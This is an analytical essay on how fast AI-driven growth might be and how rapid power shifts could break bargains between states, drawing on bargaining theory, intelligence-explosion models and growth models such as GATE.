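Everything so far assumes that the benefits the states are dividing stay the same every year. Takeoff would probably make them grow, so that most of their value lies in the years after the power shift. Powell models a similar case in which the annual benefit varies at random. Bargaining is more likely to fail in a year with low benefits, because the rising state has less to hand over while the future benefits at stake are no smaller. With the numbers used above, a year that brings half the usual benefits would lower the take-it-or-leave-it threshold from about 3 points to about half a point. Rapid growth makes every year resemble a low-benefit year, because its benefits are small compared with those of later years.

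The following extension is an illustration built on the published conditions, not a published result. Let w be the *later share of value*, the share of the stake's present value that arrives from year T onwards. The benefits that arrive before the shift are then worth 1 − w instead of 1 − δ^T, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Krainin's condition becomes

w·pT − p0 > d/(1 − d).

When the stake is constant, w equals δ^T, and w is larger when the stake grows. In the table, the annual benefit jumps to a multiple of its present size when power shifts, then stays there. The states start with equal power, fighting destroys 20 percent of the stake, and the annual discount factor is 0.96.

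| Size of the later annual benefit | Later share of value (w), shift after 5 years | Rise in p needed over 5 years | Longest delay at which a total shift still breaks the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.82 | 42 points | 7 years |
| 2 times | 0.90 | 33 points | 12.5 years |
| 10 times | 0.98 | 27 points | 36 years |
| 100 times | 0.998 | 25 points | 87 years |

Growing stakes remove the protection that discounting gave to bargains, though they don't push the shift needed to break one below 25 points, the threshold for very patient states. With a constant stake, the rising state can offer its rival 18 percent of the total value during the first five years. If the stake is about to grow tenfold, those years hold only about 2 percent, and giving all of it away hardly changes the rival's calculation.

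Ordinary growth already has some of this effect. If benefits grow by 3 percent a year forever, each year's delay reduces the value of the remaining stake by only about 1 percent instead of 4, and a total shift can take about 25 years and still break the bargain. The seven-year limit therefore depends heavily on treating the stake as constant. If benefits grow faster than about 4.2 percent a year forever, their sum is infinite with this discount factor, so w is defined only if growth eventually slows. If the slowdown is far enough away, w is close to 1 in practice.

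For a rising state that makes all the offers, w stands for the share of value that arrives after the present year, and it replaces δ in the same way:

w·p1 − p0 > (1 − w)·d/(1 − d).

As w approaches 1, the right side approaches zero and almost any rise in p breaks the bargain. With steady 3 percent growth, the threshold is below 1 point a year if the two states start out even. If the annual benefit were to jump tenfold next year and stay there, a rise in p of about 0.3 points would be enough. Even a generous income this year would not compensate the declining state for a permanently weaker claim on much larger benefits later.

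Older work on conflict found the same tendency without AI. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) modelled rivals in which the one that does better today also does better tomorrow. The rewards of victory therefore compound, and war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. A takeoff in which early leads grow would strengthen both parts of this argument, because it would make an early win more valuable and put more of the total value after that win.

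Growth can also make the costs of conquest less of a deterrent. The conditions above treat the damage from fighting as a fixed fraction of the stake, so the damage grows in proportion to the stake. Some costs, however, are fixed sums. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that sums that are very large today might seem trivial after rapid AI-driven growth. If conquest costs the attacker a fifth of today's annual benefit every year, that sum is only 2 percent of a benefit ten times as large. The paper suggests that a state could increase the assets it leaves with a third party as its economy grows, or choose assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

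### Whether the winner inherits the growth

The extended conditions assume that whoever wins a fight today also receives the later growth, minus the fraction that fighting destroys. That might be true if a declining state sabotaged its rival and carried on with its own AI programme. But if a war wrecked the supply of chips or ended AI development for everyone, the assumption would be false, and peace would allow growth that the winner of a war could not get.

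Suppose a stake would grow tenfold after five years of peace, while a war would destroy a fifth of it and prevent any growth. If each side is equally likely to win, fighting is worth 40 percent of the present stake to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, it could receive benefits worth up to 18 percent of the present stake before the shift. A credible claim to less than 3 percent of the later benefits would make up the difference. Counting the lost growth, war loses about 90 percent of what peace would have produced, far more than the fifth it destroys directly.

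Even so, the declining state needs some assurance that it will receive that small share. If it expects to get nothing after the shift, it still has reason to fight, because 40 percent of the present stake is worth more than five years of benefits. Very fast growth means a small concession is enough, but it doesn't ensure that the rising state will offer one.

Powell models the same choice, between a larger share of a smaller total and a smaller share of a larger one, over two periods. A faction in power can invest in future prosperity, but doing so may reduce its chance of staying in power. Suppose investing costs a tenth of this year's benefits and doubles next year's, all of which go to whoever is then in power. A faction that has a 50 percent chance of staying in power without investing will invest as long as doing so leaves its chance above 30 percent. If investing would multiply next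 year's benefits by ten, the faction would accept a chance as low as 6 percent. Higher growth therefore makes the faction willing to accept a greater risk of losing power, provided that the growth depends on taking that risk.

The assumption that fighting settles everything also matters more when the stake grows. Leventoğlu and Slantchev counted 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 and found that 67 ended without total military victory for either side. If a war's settlement holds for only five years and the stake then grows tenfold, the settlement covers about 2 percent of the total value. A declining state that expected to keep what it won would greatly overrate the benefits of attacking, unless victory also changed which side reached advanced AI first.

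### A small share of a very large stake

The calculations assume that twice as much wealth is twice as good. Governments and their citizens may not value wealth that way, especially if AI makes everyone far richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever won the race to superintelligence would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It reasons that a guarantee of 20 percent of power and resources afterwards is worth more than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, whereas the simple bargaining model values the two equally.

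A rough calculation shows how much diminishing returns could matter. Suppose both governments value wealth by its square root, so that quadrupling it only doubles its value. A 20 percent chance at everything is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 4 percent share. An even fight that destroys a fifth of the stake is worth a guaranteed 20 percent, compared with 40 percent for a government that values every dollar equally. Now suppose p rises to 0.9 and nearly all the value arrives after the shift. The rising state could be satisfied with 65 percent of the stake, leaving up to 35 percent for the declining state. The bargain holds because the declining state needs only 20 percent to prefer it to an even fight before the shift. Without diminishing returns, the declining state would insist on 40 percent and could get at most 28.

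This depends on the weaker state keeping some bargaining leverage. If the rising state makes every offer, diminishing returns make matters worse, because a weaker state that dislikes gambling will accept very little to avoid a fight. In the same example, it would accept less than 1 percent of the stake after the shift. Knowing this, it would fight while the odds were still even.

Diminishing returns are also more plausible for consumption than for security. Someone with ten times today's income may care little about having twenty times, but a government with a tenth of a vastly larger world economy could still fear a neighbour with the other nine tenths. It might care about the gap as much as about its own wealth, and growth does not shrink the gap.

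The proposed agreement would also have to be binding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that the winner will no longer have an incentive to share power once superintelligence exists, and that the time to make such a deal is therefore before anyone knows who will win. Uncertainty about the winner gives both states a reason to sign but gives the eventual winner no reason to comply, so the loser's 20 percent is only as secure as its remaining ability to punish a breach.

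## What models of AI research say about speed

Some forecasters express the speed of takeoff as the time between two milestones, and others as the number of years of ordinary AI progress that would fit into one year. Calculating the capability gap between two states requires converting either estimate into a growth rate for effective compute. An average rate over the whole takeoff is not enough, because the conditions for a bargain depend on the two sides' relative power at particular dates.

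Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). At that rate, a follower six months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute. If progress becomes three times as fast, three years of growth fit into one, and effective compute grows 1,000-fold a year. A follower six months behind then has about 1/32 of the leader's effective compute.

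### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy measured takeoff from AI that could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily perform all of them. "Readily" meant that a firm could profitably automate the task with less than a year of engineering work. Davidson's best guess was that the second AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, and would arrive about three years later.

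Two feedback loops produce this speed, one through investment and the other through automated research. AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while research spending was only about $20 billion a year for AI software and $100 billion for hardware. Investors would therefore have reason to spend far more, and the money would buy more chips, cheaper chips and better algorithms. AI would also take over a growing part of the research that improves AI. Davidson expected AI to automate this research sooner than most other work, so the second loop would already be strong by the time AI could do 20 percent of cognitive work.

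Growth of 10,000-fold in three years averages a little over 20-fold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed 5-fold a year during takeoff and could reach 100-fold. Growing 10,000-fold would take nearly six years at 5-fold a year and two years at 100-fold. The report estimated about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 40 percent chance that it would last more than five.

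Much of this uncertainty is about the size of the gap. AI might automate a fifth of cognitive tasks by using its memory and vast practice data, yet remain far from mastering tasks where those advantages don't help. Davidson also expected deployment to lag behind ability, with about ten years between AI's use in 20 percent of economic tasks and its use in more than 95 percent.

The model originally predicted AGI in about 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than it assumed, and updating it with newer data moves its forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). More recent work focuses on a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate without more chips. A company can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

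### The research equation

Most of these newer models use an equation from economics, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe growth when new ideas become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour, human and artificial. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

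growth rate = E^λ / A^β.

If β is 1 and the amount of labour stays the same, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

While people do the research, E rises only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, the same chips can run more researchers, or more capable ones, as software improves. If research labour rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). When λ exceeds β, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate, so the next doubling takes less time. When β is larger, progress slows even though AI does all the research. Researchers often state the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r is λ divided by β and is called the *returns to research effort*.

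Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. These take about 17 months if the first takes 4.5 months, which is close to the recent pace for training efficiency. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

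With these numbers, most of the growth comes late. Software improves about 13-fold in the first year, but little more than five months later, at the ninth doubling, it is 512 times as good as at the start. Taken literally, the equation reaches infinity in the nineteenth month, so something it leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

This example uses a surprisingly high value of λ, which implies that doubling research labour more than doubles the speed of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) both exclude this possibility by capping λ at 1. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

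The returns to research effort matter more. The table shows illustrative results from the equation for several estimates of r, most of them from a list that Tadepalli compiled. The calculations use a λ of 1 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, with no limit on how good software can become.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Growth in the first year | Growth in the second year | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
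|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (computer chess) | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | never |
| 1.07 (efficiency of recent AI models) | 7-fold | 9-fold | 7.6 years |
| 1.20 (computer vision) | 8-fold | 24-fold | 3.1 years |
| 1.39 (average of three areas of AI) | 10-fold | more than 2,000-fold | 1.9 years |
| 1.89 (language models) | 18-fold | no finite value | 1.2 years |

The estimates imply fairly similar growth in the first year but very different growth in the second, and the data cannot show which estimate is right. For the three areas that Chan and colleagues use, the 90 percent intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would slow down.

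The estimates may also share some biases. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some algorithms help much more at large scale, so r could be lower when the supply of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher. Researchers also have to use rough measures of labour, such as the number of people who have published papers in a field. Economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far from the conditions of a takeoff.

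### How much progress would fit into a year

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. In the Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate how far and how fast that progress would go. They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They simulate software progress with the company's stock of chips held fixed.

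Three inputs largely determine the results. The first is the immediate speed-up in software progress when this AI arrives, estimated at 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8. The second is r, estimated at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits, estimated at 6 to 16 factors of ten. A fourth input, the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel, matters less.

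The simulation moves forward one doubling of software quality at a time. At each step, r determines whether the next doubling takes more or less time than the last. The value of r also falls slightly at each step and reaches zero at the limit, where progress stops. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. They also estimated about a 40 percent chance that three years of progress would fit into four months.

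At the recent rate of tenfold a year, three years of progress multiply effective compute by 1,000, and ten years multiply it by 10 billion. This conversion is loose because the simulation assumes that software quality was doubling every three months before automation. That is a 16-fold increase a year from software alone, which is more than the tenfold figure for software and chips together. The 1,000-fold figure is therefore best treated as a low estimate for three years of progress.

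A rough calculation suggests that the three-year result depends more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of recent progress. With no new chips, software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of overall progress in one. If the initial speed-up stayed constant all year, there would be about a 60 percent chance, under their distribution, that it was large enough. Ten years of progress in one would need a speed-up of more than 20 times, which has about a 17 percent chance. Both figures are close to the published results, although the calculation leaves out acceleration and limits.

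The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would accelerate overall progress. Their answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold and averaged 5-fold, which implies a 10-fold speed-up for software. When the same researchers estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, their answers implied 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

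Limited computing power for experiments could also slow progress. Researchers have to test new algorithms, and if the workforce grows 900-fold while the stock of chips stays fixed, each researcher has far fewer chips. In the simulation, extra labour can always make up for some of this scarcity. But Chan and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu (2025) found limited data suggesting that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Developers may learn little from small tests about what works at the frontier, though they already extrapolate successfully from some very small ones.

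A real company would probably keep adding chips during this period, which would speed up progress beyond what the simulation shows. The simulation also leaves out pauses for safety testing, legal review or understanding what the AI has built, all of which would slow progress.

### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes growth in computing power and treats coding and research judgement as separate skills. It has three stages. The first ends with an *Automated Coder*, AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. The second ends with AI that matches the best human researcher in *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines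 superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Better research taste partly makes up for a shortage of chips because it gets more out of each experiment, while writing code faster helps less and less once the shortage limits progress. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in taste alone are usually enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, but this is not typical. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before if only taste improved. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations.

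Lifland's version of the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43 percent chance that it arrives within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. These odds are measured from the Automated Coder, which comes before AI has automated all of AI research, so they are not directly comparable with Forethought's.

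The model's website now plots progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. In the model, the index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and it is currently rising by about 15 points a year. If the index gains 45 points in a simulated year, effective compute grows as much in that year as it would in three years at the current rate. If the current rate is tenfold a year, that is 1,000-fold growth.

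The model's dates depend heavily on one uncertain input. The first version used the *time horizon* of AI models to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this measure. Each doubling of the time horizon might take less progress than the last, and one of the model's 33 parameters controls this effect. Changing that parameter can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026.

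Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, built an alternative model with eight parameters. It doesn't use time horizons, and it assumes that AI never automates all of AI research, so the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If AI does 99 percent of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 percent, and research labour becomes at most 100 times as productive. The median date for 99 percent automation is late 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's, and AI software is between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient as today's.

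These numbers imply that software efficiency grows by an average of only about 2-fold to 6-fold a year over the nine years from the start of 2026, compared with 5-fold a year at the start of the model. Software therefore improves at roughly its present pace or more slowly, because diminishing returns offset most of the enormous increase in research output. Growth in the supply of chips would add to this. Kwa offers the model as a forecast of when automation will arrive, not what happens afterwards, and thinks that superhuman research taste could make takeoff faster.

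The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later revision adds two ways of predicting the milestone that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

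Using the preferred method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently makes these engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All three methods give similar dates. The forecasters find this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

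The revision also makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now includes the time it takes to train new AI systems that incorporate software improvements. One of the forecasters gives a 25 percent chance that unknown delays would prevent any takeoff shorter than six months. All the group's forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows development, so they don't account for a restraint agreement between states.

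### What retraining changes

In the research equation, improvement is continuous, with every discovery immediately making all the AI researchers a little better. In practice, many discoveries help only after a company has trained a new model, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*, and shows that it determines which kinds of growth are possible.

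If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large each step is. It can still grow faster than exponentially while remaining finite, and Ord argues that accelerating growth would normally take this form. Capability could become infinite only if generation times shrank towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fitted into a finite period. Eth and Davidson had considered AI that repeatedly speeds up its own training, which would shorten each generation, but Ord expects training times eventually to reach a minimum.

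In a simple calculation with the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues, software improves about 5-fold in the first year and about 20-fold in the second if the AI workforce improves only once every three months, when a new model is ready. If the workforce improves continuously, software improves 13-fold in the first year and passes every finite level before the end of the second.

Retraining therefore delays rapid growth by perhaps a year but does not prevent it. This delay matters little for a bargain between states, because the size of the power shift needed to break the bargain rises only slowly with the time the shift takes. Ord also notes that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

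### Better researchers or more of them

Another weakness of the research equation is its assumption that enough poor researchers are equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli replaces this assumption with two separate kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does per chip on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed.

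In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability both to improve quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster and faster, but the tasks left to people still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. The explosion can happen without AI automating every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

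Each condition has its own version of r and is met only if that r exceeds 1. For capability, Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45. That estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and on an estimate that each doubling lets AI do 60 percent of the research work that previously only people could do. For efficiency, the central estimate is 1.07. Both estimates have wide ranges that extend below 1.

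Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. This is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations use noisy historical data and leave out limits on chips for training and experiments. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of simulations, which is a more robust result. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

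The 49 percent figure is also a poor guide to speed, because Tadepalli counts any progress that keeps accelerating by itself as an explosion, however gradual the acceleration. In the illustrative table, an r of 1.07 gives 7-fold growth in the first year and 9-fold growth in the second, and progress takes more than seven years to become ten times as fast. A government could see AI improve at close to the usual rate for several years during an intelligence explosion in this sense. Forethought's 60 percent figure is for a much more abrupt change, and it includes the initial speed-up from automation, which can be large even if r is below 1.

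### Speed-ups inside AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development. That evidence has to come from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI systems wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026.

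AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up by a similar amount. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff estimated on average that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. An earlier METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, though METR believes these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project cites both results and suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimated the benefit.

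Epoch AI, a research group, looked for signs of a speed-up in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had language models estimate how long each change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built different things.

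Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster AI itself is improving. Anthropic put the effect of Mythos on its overall research and development at "well short of" a doubling. METR (2026) explains that researchers could still be working more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. It guesses that overall progress from research and development would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, and that this could happen within about a year of July 2026.

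Others convert productivity gains into overall progress very differently. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of overall progress would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up the staff's work about 5-fold would be enough. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8-fold. The same productivity survey could therefore mean that AI progress is close to doubling in speed or still far from it.

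Even a doubling in the pace of software progress would widen the capability gap between states. If software provides half of the recent tenfold annual growth in effective compute, and the supply of chips keeps growing at its current rate, the doubling would raise total growth to about 32-fold a year. A state with a six-month lead would then have between 5 and 6 times as much effective compute as its rival, compared with about 3 times today.

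## What models of economic growth say about speed

A state can copy better software onto all its computers within hours, but if AI designs a better drone overnight, a factory still needs motors, batteries and explosives to build it. Armies, factories and energy supplies depend on physical production, which may speed up later than AI research and by much less. Output also matters to a bargain because it largely determines how much the states will have to divide.

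Growth models usually give an annual percentage, which is easier to picture as a doubling time. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent growth, roughly the recent world average, and in about 2.6 years at 30 percent. Over ten years, an economy becomes about a third larger at 3 percent growth and almost 14 times as large at 30 percent. Effective compute has recently grown much faster than either rate, increasing tenfold each year.

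The term *explosive growth* has two meanings in this literature. Some writers use it for growth above 30 percent a year, and others for growth that keeps getting faster. An economy that grew at a steady 35 percent would be explosive only in the first sense.

### How automation could make growth explode

An ordinary economy cannot grow quickly just by saving more. If a firm with ten workers and ten machines buys an eleventh machine, no one is free to run it, so extra machines add less and less. The supply of workers depends on population, which grows slowly.

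Once machines can do workers' jobs, firms can use their profits to add labor as well as tools by building more machines. Suppose $100 worth of chips, robots and power plants produces $60 of output a year after running costs and wear, and the owners reinvest half of that. The stock of machines then grows by 30 percent a year, and output grows at the same rate as long as new machines produce as much per dollar as the old ones, even if technology never improves.

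Research can also make growth accelerate. A larger machine workforce can do more research, which makes the next generation of machines more productive, so each round of investment earns more than the last. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu collected the arguments for and against explosive growth in a 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They identified three possible causes of such growth. AI workers could restore increasing returns, so that doubling the inputs more than doubles output. The AI workforce could expand very quickly. And automating many tasks within a few years could produce a large jump in output, even if growth slowed afterwards.

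*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of estimates, includes a model by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18 percent a year. Wages fall by about 85 percent in the same scenario, because workers compete with machines that firms can keep adding. Governments would therefore have strong reasons to intervene long before automation was complete.

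### Weak links

Much of the case against explosive growth is that tasks depend on one another. Suppose a company takes ten days to design a product and ten days to build it. If AI makes the design instantaneous, the company can finish a product in half the time, but further improvements in design won't make it any faster. Charles Jones, the economist behind the research equation, calls the slow steps *weak links*.

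Growth models often represent this dependence with a single number, ρ, which is negative when one task is a poor substitute for another. Suppose machines supply unlimited labour for a share s of all tasks, and the people who used to do those tasks leave the workforce. The economy's combined labour input then grows by a factor of (1 − s)^(1/ρ), and most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. With ρ at −0.65, the default value that Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux*, automating 30 percent of tasks multiplies labour by 1.7, automating 90 percent by about 35, and automating 99 percent by about 1,200.

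Physical work may be among those last tasks. One forecast in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* puts cognitive work at about 60 percent of the wage bill. If AI did all of that work and none of the rest, the same formula gives about four times as much labour. Assuming that labour has a weight of 65 percent in production, output would rise about 2.5-fold before any new investment. Over ten years, that is about 10 percent growth a year. If the displaced office workers all moved into physical jobs, annual growth would be about 16 percent. Either way, growth from this source would end after the decade unless robots began to take over the physical work. This rough calculation suggests that AI without robots could transform an economy without raising growth to 30 percent a year.

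Several other things could slow growth. Laws might reserve some jobs, such as judge and lawyer, for people. Chips need electricity, and global demand from AI data centres could reach 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level, according to an estimate cited in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2025). Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues 2026). Firms also take time to adopt what AI can already do, and Davidson's 2023 report allowed about ten years for this.

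Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine such objections and tentatively judged that most were unlikely to be decisive. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Their open questions included how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would limit production.

### Epoch AI's model of the world economy

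Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines many of these forces in one simulation. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. The resulting effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do them. These workers produce output together with people, ordinary capital and natural resources, and part of the output pays for the next round of investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

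While automation is under way, the model's economy grows by 6 to 60 percent a year, which is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent. Most of the gains arrive over roughly a decade. Potlogea, who teaches economics at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, expected the model to produce explosive growth but were surprised by how early it appeared. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year once AI can do about 50 to 70 percent of them.

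The weak-links formula helps explain this. If displaced workers move to the tasks that remain, automating 30 percent of tasks multiplies labour by 2.5 instead of 1.7. That would raise output by about 80 percent before any new investment. If this increase took three or four years, growth would average 16 to 22 percent a year. In this model, weak links limit how far output can rise at each level of automation, but they don't prevent rapid growth while automation is increasing.

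Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions to slow growth in the model: AI developers capture only part of the value they create and so invest less, investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three assumptions, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

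The model is much less useful for predicting dates. Its default forecast is 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation and doubts about robotics, but cannot tell which matters most.

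Some of the model's simplifications make growth too fast. It assumes that AI can replace manual workers without robots, and it leaves out the time that new technology takes to spread. Others have the opposite effect. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which could make its estimates too low. The model also cannot represent a software intelligence explosion as most people imagine one, because in the model software would improve that quickly only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000 percent a year. The two kinds of error may not cancel out, because a state could gain far better software well before the growth that the model predicts, and far more factories well after it.

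### Feedback between research and output

Models of AI research can leave out the wider economy, and GATE leaves out research in other fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. Its model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better AI software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let AI companies run more experiments. A second feedback loop runs through the economy, because higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

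This makes acceleration easier than in models of software alone, because other fields and higher spending can reinforce a software loop that would fade by itself. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite growth.

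According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether they will be, since sceptics expect some important tasks to remain unautomated for a long time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives another reason for a slower timetable: research may not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers working in parallel.

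Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to ask whether AI progress has already begun to sustain its own acceleration. They measure each link in a feedback loop as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, adjusted for how much harder new ideas become to find. In one loop, AI helps with software research. In two others, AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data in one and more computing power for research in the other. Progress accelerates by itself if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1. For example, three loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.25 would together be enough, although none would be enough alone.

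The data allow only a rough estimate for the software loop. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. In the past, 1 percent more research effort has improved algorithms by about 1 percent. For progress to sustain itself, a 0.065-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

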